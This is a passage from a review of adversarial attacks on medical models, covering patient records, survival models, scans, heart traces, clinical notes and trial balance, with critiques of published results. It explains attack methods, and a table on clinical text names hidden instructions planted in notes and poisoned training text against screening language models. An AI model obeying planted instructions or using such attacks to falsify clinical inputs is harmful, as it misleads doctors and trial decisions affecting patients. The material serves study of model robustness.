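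Research on subgroup identification has advanced without addressing adversarial attacks. *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (2026) groups patients by combining prognostic information with differences in treatment effect, and found a profile of patients who responded to treatment in a late-stage colorectal cancer trial. To guard against finding a subgroup by chance, it uses a calibration step that controlled false discoveries in simulations where treatment effects did not differ. An attack that moves individual patients in and out of a real subgroup is a separate problem, and the 2018 simulations remain the main evidence on it. Other items on the list, including attacks that weigh unequal costs and attacks on trials with several related outcomes, seem to have had no direct follow-up.

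## How small a change to a patient's record can mislead a model?

A small change is harder to define for a patient's record than for an image. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value of a photograph still leaves a photograph, but adding 0.1 to every field of a record produces impossible values, such as 2.1 children. Counting the altered fields doesn't solve the problem either, because changing "no diabetes" to "diabetes" alters only one field but describes a very different patient. The infant study avoided the difficulty by changing only three features and rounding them, but a general method for records needs explicit rules.

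### What a believable record allows

Consider an adult who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 86 kg. The record also contains a body mass index (BMI) of 29.8 and a field "obese: no", because obesity starts at 30. Three constraints apply to any change:

- Some fields cannot change. An adult's height is fixed, but weight is not.
- Each field has legal values. Weight must be positive, and the obesity field must be "yes" or "no".
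- Some fields must agree. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

A search that ignores the third constraint might raise the BMI to 30.1 and leave the weight at 86 kg, but a simple check would catch the mismatch. To meet the constraint, the search must also raise the weight to 87 kg and change the obesity field from "no" to "yes". Clothes and a meal can add a kilogram, which is enough here to change the weight, BMI and obesity fields.

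The first constraint depends on the purpose of the search. An attacker may be unable to change a date of birth, but a clerk can mistype one, so a test for accidental errors should let that field vary.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular data and counted how many took each constraint into account. None stated medicine as its field, and most were general or concerned computer security.

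| What the attack took into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Which fields can change | 33 |
| Which values are legal | 38 |
| Which fields must agree | 28 |
| All three | 13 |
| Whether the right answer stays the same | 6 |

Most studies that explicitly enforced agreement between fields wrote the rules by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the data. It looks for denial constraints, which are statements that certain things cannot all be true of a pair of records. In the BMI example, one such rule would be that if two people are the same height, the heavier one cannot have the lower BMI. Real data contain mistakes, so the program keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data break it.

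The attack is a version of projected gradient descent. It scales each step to the range of the field, rounds fields that must hold whole numbers, and switches categories only as a whole. During the gradient search, no numerical field may move by more than a thirtieth of its range. The attack also freezes the least useful fields one at a time, so that few end up changed. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the altered record until it satisfies the mined rules. On tables of 10 to 13 fields describing websites, bank customers and incomes, successful attacks changed 15–30% of the fields, or roughly two to four. When Ben-Tov's team instead used rules from an older mining method, 87.6% of attempts on the website data fooled the model while obeying the rules, compared with at most 60% in earlier work.

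On the bank data, 12% of genuine records broke at least one mined rule, while a quarter of the records that the team had deliberately corrupted broke none. The BMI rule above can also miss a false BMI, because it catches one only if another patient of the same height has a weight and BMI that contradict it. For a trial, it is better to use the BMI formula itself as the rule. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn the attacks on 11 real phishing pages into working pages, following the mined rules helped no more than changing only a few fields.

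Rules for altering records can also be too strict. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* caps systolic blood pressure at 140 mmHg for patients under 60, 150 for those from 60 to 79, and 160 for older patients. Many real patients exceed these limits, since 140 is a common threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. The limits keep altered records unremarkable, but they also stop the search from testing the model on the sicker patients for whom a mistake may matter most.

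### When the model is right to change its answer

An altered record that satisfies every constraint is still not an adversarial example if the change also alters the right answer. For example, creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If a patient's creatinine really were higher, the risk of kidney failure would be higher too, and it would be correct for a model to raise its estimate.

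Only six of the 53 studies tried to keep a record's true label unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one that keeps each field within the range seen among records with the same label. This is weak protection in medicine, because the ranges for patients who live and patients who die overlap on almost every measurement. The review also reports that Kireev and co-workers consider the requirement unsuitable for tables. They argue that if an attacker can achieve a goal with a feasible record, the threat is real whether or not the true label has changed.

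That is reasonable for fraud, but in medicine it helps to separate changes to the record from changes to the patient. If someone enters a false creatinine value, the right answer for the patient stays the same, however large the edit, because the patient hasn't changed. Yet the false value would mislead even a perfect model. The experiment therefore shows that bad data lead to bad advice, but not whether this model is unusually fragile.

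To find a fault in the model, one has to compare its response with the change in the true risk. If $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted risk for covariates $x$ and $r(x)$ the true risk, the fault is

$$\big[\hat f(x') - \hat f(x)\big] - \big[r(x') - r(x)\big].$$

Suppose the extra kilogram in the BMI example raises the predicted risk of a complication from 18% to 24% because the model relies heavily on the obesity field. The true risk cannot plausibly jump by six percentage points at a BMI of exactly 30, so nearly all of the increase is error. If the patient had gained 30 kg, the same increase might have been correct.

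Even a perfect model flips some patients' labels after a tiny change to their records, because some patients have a true risk just below the cut-off. An experiment that reports only the share of flipped labels therefore mixes errors with correct responses to borderline cases.

### Measurement error as a yardstick

Since nobody knows $r(x)$, the practical solution is to consider only changes so small that the true risk can hardly have moved. Ordinary measurement error provides such a limit. If two records differ by no more than the error of the instruments, both could describe the same patient at the same moment, and the right treatment cannot depend on which of them the laboratory happened to report. The distance between the records is then

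$$d(x,x') = \max_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of field $i$. A distance of 1 means that no field has moved by more than its typical error.

US rules for checking laboratories allow a sodium result to differ from the target value by up to 4 mmol/L, and a creatinine result by up to 0.2 mg/dL or 10%, whichever is greater. Most results are closer to the target than this, so $\sigma_i$ should be smaller. Still, the normal range for sodium is only about 10 mmol/L wide, so an error of 4 mmol/L is a large part of it.

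Scaling by the range of the data, as CaFA does, can give a very different budget. If a single patient in a trial has a creatinine of 15 mg/dL, a thirtieth of the range is about 0.5 mg/dL. For a patient who starts at 0.9 mg/dL, a rise of that size within two days meets the standard definition of acute kidney injury, which requires a rise of only 0.3 mg/dL.

The yardstick needs adapting for yes/no fields and diagnosis codes, which have no typical size of error. For these, one could use the rate at which a second coder reading the same notes would choose a different code. The yardstick also treats errors as independent between patients, but a badly calibrated machine shifts every result at a site in the same direction.

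Trials often collect the data needed for a simple version of this test. Staff commonly take blood pressure two or three times at a visit, so an analyst could run the model on each reading and count how often its advice changes. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists input perturbations and adversarial attacks separately among its eight concepts, but a worst-case search within measurement error belongs to both.

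Whether an attack realistically imitates measurement error depends on which fields it changes. In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict long COVID in 1,006 former hospital patients, using changes that they describe as similar to laboratory noise. But the models used no laboratory results, only age, smoking and a list of yes/no illnesses. A shift of 0.1 in "has asthma" does not match any error that someone could make when recording a yes/no answer.

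Their results are also hard to interpret for other reasons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best type of model started at 0.589 and fell to 0.503 under the one-step gradient sign attack. An iterative attack with three times the budget did less damage, leaving the AUC at 0.536. A stronger attack should do at least as much harm as a weaker one, so the iterative attack probably failed to find the worst changes.

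### An attack on intensive-care records

The early experiment on real patient records is much larger. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used MIMIC-III, a public database from the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. They prepared 37,559 series of measurements, each covering 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory tests over 48 hours. They then trained a recurrent network, which processes the hours in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, to predict death in hospital, and it reached an AUC of 0.91.

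They wanted an attack that changes few entries. Small changes to everything might go unnoticed in an image, but in a medical record they could suggest several new illnesses at once. So they added a sparsity penalty. To turn a prediction of "alive" into "deceased" for a record $X$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\tilde X}\ \max\big\{Z_{\text{alive}}(\tilde X) - Z_{\text{deceased}}(\tilde X),\, -\kappa\big\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |\tilde X_{ij} - X_{ij}| .$$

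$Z$ is the network's raw score for each label, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The first term falls as the score for "deceased" rises relative to the score for "alive", and stops falling once the "deceased" score is higher by $\kappa$, which is usually 0. The second term adds $\lambda$ for each unit of change in any entry. Changing an entry therefore lowers the total only if it narrows the gap between the scores by more than $\lambda$ per unit, so most entries stay exactly as they were. The algorithm takes a gradient step, resets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, and repeats both steps until the label flips.

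In the three-covariate risk model from the first section, an attack that spread the change evenly had to move every covariate by 0.12 standard deviations. The attack that minimizes the new penalty moves only the first covariate, which has the largest weight, by $0.3/1.2 = 0.25$ standard deviations. If that covariate is blood pressure, the attack changes one field by 5 mmHg instead of changing it by 2.4 mmHg and altering two others. Sun and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their network, where attacks on fewer entries needed larger changes.

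The attacks were limited to the records of patients whom the model had classified correctly. Changing about 3% of the entries, or about 27 of the 912 in a full record, could make the model relabel more than half of the survivors as "deceased". No entry was changed by more than 0.15 of its range. Making the model relabel deceased patients as "alive" was harder.

Whether these changes are small compared with measurement error depends on the test. If the sodium values ran from 125 to 150 mmol/L after cleaning, 0.15 of the range would be just under 4 mmol/L, barely within the laboratory limit. If creatinine ran from 0.3 to 2.5 mg/dL, 0.15 of the range would be 0.33 mg/dL, outside the limit for that test. The attack also needs about 27 errors, each in the right place and direction.

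Many of those entries were filled in rather than measured. Laboratories do not test albumin every hour, so the team filled each gap with the patient's average for that test. The attack can change a filled value at hour 47 without changing the values around it, but a real error in one blood sample would change that sample's entry and, through the average, every filled entry for that test. The cleaning step also replaced unusually high and low values with earlier ones, although in intensive care such values are often real and often reflect the condition a patient is dying from.

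The labels also exaggerate the change in risk. Only 11% of the patients died, but the team trained the network on equal numbers of deaths and survivals. If the network is well calibrated on that balanced data, its 50% cut-off corresponds to a real risk of about 11%. A rise in estimated risk from 10% to 12% could then change a patient's label from "alive" to "deceased". Judging by the reported precision and recall, the model already labelled about one survivor in seven as "deceased" before any attack.

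### From an attack to a list of measurements to check

Sun and colleagues did not intend the attack as a warning about criminals. They wanted to tell doctors and nurses which measurements to take with special care. For measurement $j$ at hour $i$, their susceptibility score is

$$S_{ij} = \max_k |\Delta_{ijk}| \times \frac{\text{number of patients whose attack changed entry } (i,j)}{\text{number of patients}},$$

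where $\Delta_{ijk}$ is the change that the attack made to that entry for patient $k$. If the attack altered the last sodium value in 20% of patients, and the largest of those changes was 0.3 of the range, the score is 0.06. Adding up the 48 hours gives one score per measurement.

| Rank | "Alive" to "deceased" | Score | "Deceased" to "alive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
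| 2 | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 19 (last) | Diastolic blood pressure | 0.04 | Temperature | 0.04 |

The attack mostly changed recent hours. The team suggests that the scores could also help to decide how often to repeat expensive laboratory tests.

The idea is useful, but the formula's first factor is a maximum, so a single patient who needed an extreme change can determine it, and it tends to grow as more patients are added to the dataset. If the attack uses two measurements equally often, the formula also gives a higher score to the one that needs a larger change to flip a label. A measurement that has to move by 0.4 of its range therefore scores higher than one that has to move by 0.02, although it is less sensitive to small errors. A better list for a nurse would rank measurements by the share of patients whose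 label flips after an error the laboratory could realistically make.

The direction of each change deserves more attention than it gets. For one survivor, the attack changed the model's prediction to "deceased" by raising carbon dioxide and lowering creatinine and sodium. High carbon dioxide can mean that the lungs are failing, so the higher predicted risk may have been reasonable. Low creatinine usually means that the kidneys are working well, although it can also reflect lost muscle, so a model that links a lower value to death has probably learned something false. A doctor could tell these cases apart from the directions of the changes, but not from a ranking of scores.

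### Diagnosis codes and survival times

Many trials measure the time until a patient dies, relapses or has some other event. Statisticians call a patient censored if the study ends or the patient drops out before the event happens. Survival models handle such data, and *SurvAttack* tests how easily changes to diagnosis and drug codes mislead these models. Its data cover 77,809 hospital patients, with an average of 66 codes each, and the event is acute kidney injury. The attacker can see a model's predicted survival time but nothing inside the model.

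For each code in a patient's history, the attack considers removing it, replacing it or adding a related one. It finds related codes in a medical ontology, a tree that groups similar diseases or drugs under a common parent. Codes with the same parent can still be incompatible. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in the tree, but hardly any patient has both. The attack therefore keeps a related code only if the two occur together often enough in the data. It ranks the possible edits by

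$$h = \Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda s},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in predicted survival time and $s$ measures how similar the edited history is to the original. (To shorten the prediction instead of lengthening it, the attack reverses the sign of $h$.) It makes the best edits first, and stops when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity would fall below 0.90.

Each result is a c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Random ordering would give about 0.5, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

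| Model | No attack | Random edits | *SurvAttack* | Only patients with an observed event, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 | 0.549 → 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 | 0.550 → 0.413 |

Both models are neural versions of the Cox model, the usual method for survival data in trials. Two other networks also fell below 0.07 when the attack changed every patient's record.

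Pushing the c-index close to zero requires an attacker who edits every patient's record and already knows who will develop kidney injury, and when. The attack first shortens the predicted survival of every censored patient, then raises the predictions for patients with an observed event above them, in an order based on when their events really happened. *SurvAttack* suggests that doctors' early judgement might supply this knowledge, but it would be much less exact. The c-index falls far less in the last column, where there are no censored patients to push the other way. The models were also only slightly better than chance on those patients before the attack.

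In the worked case, the attack removed two of a patient's 44 codes, replaced four and added five, which cut the predicted survival time from 6.0 to 4.3. The true value was 6.9. The similarity score was 0.96, although the 11 changes equalled a quarter of the original number of codes. That score comes from another neural network, also pretrained to predict survival, so it may not match what a doctor would consider similar. One of the replacements swapped a barbiturate for a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, but a doctor would not treat them as the same drug.

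The attack most often added the code for a heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. *SurvAttack* itself cites evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a model that shortens the predicted time when that code is added has responded correctly to a false record. A new heart attack should also agree with blood tests, a heart trace and prescriptions, but the ontology checks none of these. Yet the co-occurrence rule excludes some believable mistakes, such as a clerk entering type 2 diabetes for type 1, which is an easy mistake to make because the codes are neighbours.

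### Do short tables leave less room?

Petersen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that models with few inputs are less vulnerable because a small table leaves less room for hidden changes and makes them easier for people to spot. If so, the danger should be modest for a typical trial, which might record 10 or 20 covariates at the start.

The first half of the argument fits the arithmetic of logistic models in the first section. If every field has a measurement error of 0.2 standard deviations, the worst case for 10 covariates with weights of 0.3 is a shift of 0.6 in the log-odds, enough to bring a 65% risk down to the 50% cut-off. For 900 entries with weights of 0.02, the worst case is 3.6, enough to bring a 97% risk below the cut-off. Random errors typically shift the two models by only 0.19 and 0.12, so a longer record greatly increases the shift a deliberate search can produce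 without increasing the typical effect of random error.

Attacks can still work when a model has fewer inputs. CaFA succeeded on tables with 10 to 13 fields, although its data were not medical and its limit on changes ignored measurement error. An attacker also may not need access to the target model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) studied networks that learn a new table from its labelled rows without further training. It found that these networks are vulnerable and can also be used to generate altered records that mislead random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods based on decision trees.

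The claim that people can spot changes more easily in a short table is much less convincing. A viewer can compare each patch of a photograph with its surroundings and with similar objects they have seen, but someone who reads a sodium value of 141 has no way to know that it should be 138. However few columns the table has, a reader can notice a change within the normal range only if a second copy, a repeat test or another field contradicts it. Detectors for altered records have the same problem.

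Testing a particular model is now cheap. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave AI agents a written procedure for auditing models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their audits correctly, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively. The procedure's single score combines resistance to the gradient sign attack with calibration, privacy and another attack, so a model could score fairly well and still be easy to mislead. The agents take the size of the allowed change from the procedure, so someone who knows the laboratory tests still has to decide that size for each field.

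## What do adversarial examples look like in scans, heart traces and clinical text?

Many entries in a trial's table come from scans, heart traces or clinical text. A radiologist or a program measures tumours on a scan, and staff enter the diameters. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and intervals measured from it show whether a drug disturbs the heartbeat. Doctors' notes record past illnesses and side effects, and language models can search the notes for eligible patients. If someone alters a scan, trace or note that a model reads, the resulting false value can still pass every check for permitted entries and matching fields.

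Small errors matter because trials use fixed cut-offs. Under the usual rules for solid tumours, a patient counts as responding once the summed diameters have shrunk by 30%. If the total was 50 mm at the start, a model that measures 35 mm instead of 36 mm changes the patient's classification from "stable" to "response". In ECGs, regulators watch the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and recover, and an average increase of about 5 milliseconds concerns them.

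### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2021

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three networks modelled on the leading medical classifiers of the time. The networks detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The team ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each scaled pixel value by at most 0.02, which is a few grey levels out of 256. They also tried patches, which cover part of the picture and can change the pixels there by any amount.

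| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise built on the target network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise built on another network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch built on the target network | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch built on another network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image of the other class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

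Each task has only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. When the noise came from the target network itself, the networks' wrong answers had an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed nearly all of these images.

Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale tested much smaller changes to cancer images in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021). They trained one network per type of scan to classify findings as malignant or benign, using 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI.

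| Budget | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |

The figures in the last row almost match the share of images that each network got wrong before the attack (24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4%). This is probably because the attack pushed each image away from the network's own answer instead of the right one, which corrects old mistakes while creating new ones. If so, a budget of 0.004 reversed nearly every answer in all three networks, and the last row doesn't show that the MRI network was the most fragile.

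These budgets are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.002 is half a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Such a file cannot store half a level, so an attacker would have to drop the change or double it to a full level. CT and MRI files usually store finer steps.

The same attack at 0.002 lowered the accuracy of a network that recognises everyday objects by only 4.2 percentage points, and Joel and colleagues conclude that medical networks are more vulnerable. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, are more cautious about such comparisons. They found that noise becomes visible at lower levels on some kinds of image than on others, and was most visible on X-rays, so attacks with the same budget may not be equally hard to see.

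One of the Yale results has a use even if nobody ever attacks a scan. The team ranked the images by how small a change reversed the network's answer and removed the most sensitive 20%. Accuracy on the remaining CT images rose by 5.9 points, to about 81%. This implies that the network was right on only about 52% of the images they removed, hardly better than a coin toss. Papangelou's team had proposed using nearby adversarial patients as a warning to doctors, and here such a warning would have picked out real mistakes. (The network's own confidence might pick out many of the same images, since it also falls near the boundary.)

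### Why some attacks transfer

Finlayson and colleagues made transfer fairly easy by building the noise on a substitute network with the same design and training data as the target. Both networks had also started from the same network, pre-trained to recognise everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection.

Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The table gives the AUC when both networks have the same design and training data, averaged over two attack methods and two designs.

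| Target network | Attacker's network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Trained from scratch | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Trained from scratch | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Trained from scratch | Pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

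An AUC of 0.00 means that practically every diseased eye received a lower predicted risk than every healthy one. When the team shuffled the positions of the noise values, a retina network trained from scratch still had an AUC of 0.85, so the damage came from the noise's pattern rather than its amount.

Noise transfers between two networks when their decision boundaries are similar. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks have similar boundaries because they keep features learned from ImageNet. The lymph-node results fit this explanation. Pre-training did not improve accuracy there, which suggests that the networks kept few of those features, and pre-training also weakened transfer.

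Keeping training data private gave only limited protection. For networks trained from scratch, the retina AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 when the attacker had to train on different patients, and to 0.75 when the attacker also had only half as many. But hospitals with small private datasets commonly start from a public pre-trained network. In the experiment closest to that case, an attacker with none of the target's patients still cut the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. A network trained from scratch on equally few images resisted the attack almost completely, but its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack.

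### Foundation models and chatbots that read images

All of these networks are now old. Developers increasingly build on foundation models, which are large networks that one group trains on a huge dataset and others reuse for many tasks. If a shared starting point helps attacks transfer between models, this practice should make the problem worse.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, found that a single noise pattern can mislead more than one model. They made the pattern using UNI2-h, a foundation model for microscope images, and added it to every test image in a task that sorted small squares of bowel tissue into nine types. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell from about 97% to 12%, close to guessing. The pattern also worked on models that weren't used to make it, lowering accuracy from 97% to 26% with Virchow2 and from 96% to 49%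 with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on accuracy.

The pattern was less effective on images of other cancers from a different collection, where accuracy fell by about 20%. The budget was also large, at 20 grey levels out of 255, which is about eight times the limit chosen by Bortsova and colleagues, above which noise on pathology images became noticeable. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

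Chatbots that accept images can also be misled. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered scans and skin photographs without access to the target models. In one case, a model described a brain MRI with a possible tumour as normal. A language model graded how far each answer had turned into a believable wrong diagnosis, and the attack scored 0.79 against InternVL, a general model, and 0.68 against BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical one. The attack was less successful against two models that reason before answering, scoring up to 0.48 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, and 0.39 against the medical model MedVLM-R1.

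Some of that score may be ordinary error. Halving the noise's strength lowered Gemini's score from 0.48 to 0.34, but halving it again lowered the score only to 0.33. The score would level off like this if the model already misreads some unaltered scans. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) measured the effect of everyday faults directly, using 40 kinds of image corruption instead of searching for the worst case. Accuracy on questions about the images dropped by less than 20% for medical models and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medical training therefore seems to help with poor images, but BioMedLlama-Vision's score shows that it doesn't always protect a model from deliberate noise.

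These experiments do not show directly that adversarial noise could change a trial result. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a regulator that requires a network to measure tumours on chest scans, and a company that alters the scans to guarantee a positive result. But their attacks changed yes-or-no labels, whereas tumour response depends on a diameter, which a model gets by outlining the tumour. To fake a response, the company would have to add noise that shrinks the outline by a believable amount on the follow-up scan, and leave the first scan unaltered. Outlining models are also vulnerable to other image problems. In *MedFM-Robust*, nine of the 15 corruptions that damaged their performance most were faults specific to medical images. Researchers who use such a model in a trial should worry at least as much about a change of scanner between visits as about an attack.

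### Heart traces

People notice a kink in a line more easily than a speck in a picture, so the usual attack, the gradient sign method, is harder to hide in an ECG than in an image. The method moves each voltage reading up or down without regard to its neighbours. If one reading rises by 10 units and the next falls by 10, a jump of 20 units appears within a few thousandths of a second. These jumps form a row of small square steps, which a beating heart does not produce.

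Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, published in *Nature Medicine* the following year, solved this by averaging. If $\delta_t$ is the change to the reading at time $t$, the smoothed change is

$$\tilde\delta_t = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_{t-k},$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are largest for the nearest readings. Take the changes +10, +10, −10, +10, −10 and, for simplicity, give equal weight to each reading and its two neighbours. The middle three changes become +3.3, +3.3 and −3.3, and the largest jump between them falls from 20 units to 6.7.

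Smoothing a finished attack also shrinks the change, which could make the attack fail. Han and colleagues instead searched for the changes that do the most damage after smoothing. A filter that removes jagged noise may therefore leave the attack largely intact.

The attack targeted a network that had won a 2017 competition to sort short heart traces into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The network classified 88% of traces correctly. The attack changed its answer on 74% of the test traces it had classified correctly. Medical Xpress (2020) reported this as 74% of normal traces being mistaken for atrial fibrillation, but the figure covers all the classes. It also reported that the researchers thought a real attack would be difficult because it would need direct access to a device's data.

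Two specialists then compared altered traces with the originals. On average, they judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs showed the same class of rhythm, so the alterations had rarely changed the correct classification. They correctly picked out the altered trace 95% of the time for the jagged attack and 62% for the smooth one, where guessing would give 50%.

Han and colleagues also added random noise to their successful fakes and smoothed them again. This still produced fakes that fooled the network for 87.6% of the traces they tried, and they conclude that adversarial examples are not rare. The experiment shows that a little extra noise from the equipment would not undo an attack. It is weaker evidence that adversarial examples arise by accident, because every new trace started from one that a deliberate search had found.

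*ECGadv* (2019) suggests why specialists can read the rhythm of an altered trace correctly but miss the tampering. Three cardiologists gave the altered traces the same labels as the originals and thought the slight changes might be instrument noise. Most of the changes were in the low parts of the wave, whereas cardiologists judge rhythm by the distance between peaks.

That is reassuring for a trial that counts episodes of atrial fibrillation and has a cardiologist confirm each one, but less so for a trial that measures the QT interval, which ends where a low, rounded wave returns to the baseline. A slight change there could plausibly move a model's reading by a few milliseconds and still look like noise. This is conjecture, because both studies attacked rhythm classifiers. A drug trial averages the interval over many patients, so an attacker would have to shift many traces in the same direction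 to move the average by 5 milliseconds.

### When "small" means the same clinical meaning

In text, the size of an edit reveals little about its effect. Deleting one word from "no evidence of metastasis" reverses the finding, while "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words and mean the same thing. So the budget has to limit the change in meaning:

$$\max_{x'}\ L(\theta,x',y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x')=m(x),$$

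where $m(x)$ is what a doctor would understand from note $x$. No program computes $m$ exactly, so a person or another model has to judge whether two notes agree, and the result depends on that judge. The search changes too. There is no word halfway between "mild" and "severe", so an attacker cannot take a small step along the gradient and has to try substitutions, much as spammers did in 2004.

Suppose that a trial excludes anyone who has had a heart attack in the past six months, and a patient had one eight months ago. Several things could make a screening model reject this eligible patient:

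| Change | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "MI 8/12 ago", a doctor's shorthand for eight months | In the model, which may take 8/12 for a date |
| Planted false detail | "Heart attack two months ago" | In the record, which would mislead a careful doctor too |
| Hidden instruction | A sentence in the note that tells the model to reject the patient | In a system that lets a note give orders |
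| Poisoned training text | The note is unchanged, but the model learned from false articles | In the model's training data, outside the trial |

Only the rewording is an adversarial example in the strict sense. The planted detail resembles the false creatinine value in the previous section, although a language model can worsen the damage by building on it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent answers can "amplify false premises" and convey more certainty than the evidence justifies. A good screening system would check the date of the heart attack against the hospital's other records before relying on it.

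Hidden instructions are a separate problem, because the model has to read the note without following any instructions in it. Ghosh and colleagues observe that earlier attacks of this kind on medical models mostly tried to elicit harmful content rather than wrong diagnoses. Poisoned training text has the widest reach, since it could affect every trial that uses the model without leaving a trace in any trial's own records.

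Finlayson and colleagues describe a subtler manipulation in billing, where every code or phrase is true but the combination brings an unusually high payment. Similarly, a referral letter could mention only the facts that fit a trial's entry criteria, and no check for false statements would catch the omissions.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how easily rewording a note can make a screening model give the wrong answer. Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of the ways to phrase a given note, and that these failures are independent. Someone who tries 50 phrasings has a $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, chance of finding at least one that fails. A coordinator who believes that a patient qualifies may do this without intending an attack, by rewording the note until the model marks the patient as eligible.

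A fair test would therefore use many phrasings of each note that doctors have confirmed mean the same thing, and measure how many notes have at least one phrasing that changes the model's answer. It should also include small edits that change the correct answer, such as deleting "no", because a model that ignores the details of a note would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What people would see, and what a trial would record

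| Altered input | What a person would see | What it could change in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with faint noise | Little at small budgets, though noise shows sooner on X-rays | Tumour response or progression, if a model measures the tumour |
| Scan with a patch | The patch, which is often obvious, as *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* notes | The same, if nobody looks at the scan |
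| Heart trace with jagged changes | Square steps | Recorded episodes of irregular rhythm |
| Heart trace with smooth changes | Something like instrument noise | The same, and possibly the QT interval |
| Reworded note | Every word, but nothing that looks wrong | Who enters the trial, or which side effects a model extracts |

The timing of a change matters as much as its visibility. If someone alters a note before randomisation, the wrong patients may enter the trial, but the trial still assigns them to its arms at random. The comparison between arms stays fair, although it may apply to a different population from the one in the protocol.

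Altered scans or ECGs at follow-up can distort the comparison between arms, but only if the false readings favour one arm. Many trials hide treatment assignments from the people who read the scans. Someone who alters scans without knowing the assignments will create false responses at similar rates in both arms, which mostly makes a real difference harder to see. To make a useless drug look effective, the attacker has to know or guess who received it.

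## Can a well-balanced trial still give a badly wrong answer?

A well-balanced trial can give a badly wrong answer even if every record in it is true. A trial's estimate depends on which patients end up in which arm, and an unlucky allocation can put more of the patients who would have done well anyway on the new drug. Trial designers try to prevent this through covariate balance, making the arms similar in age and other covariates. In *Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust* (2024), Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk searched for "worst-case treatment assignments", which look almost perfectly balanced but produce the largest possible error.

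### Two ways to balance the arms

The standardised difference in means is the gap between the two arms' averages for a covariate, divided by that covariate's standard deviation. If the average ages are 61 and 59 and the standard deviation is 10 years, the standardised difference is 0.2. To combine several covariates, Babaei's team either add up the absolute differences or take the largest.

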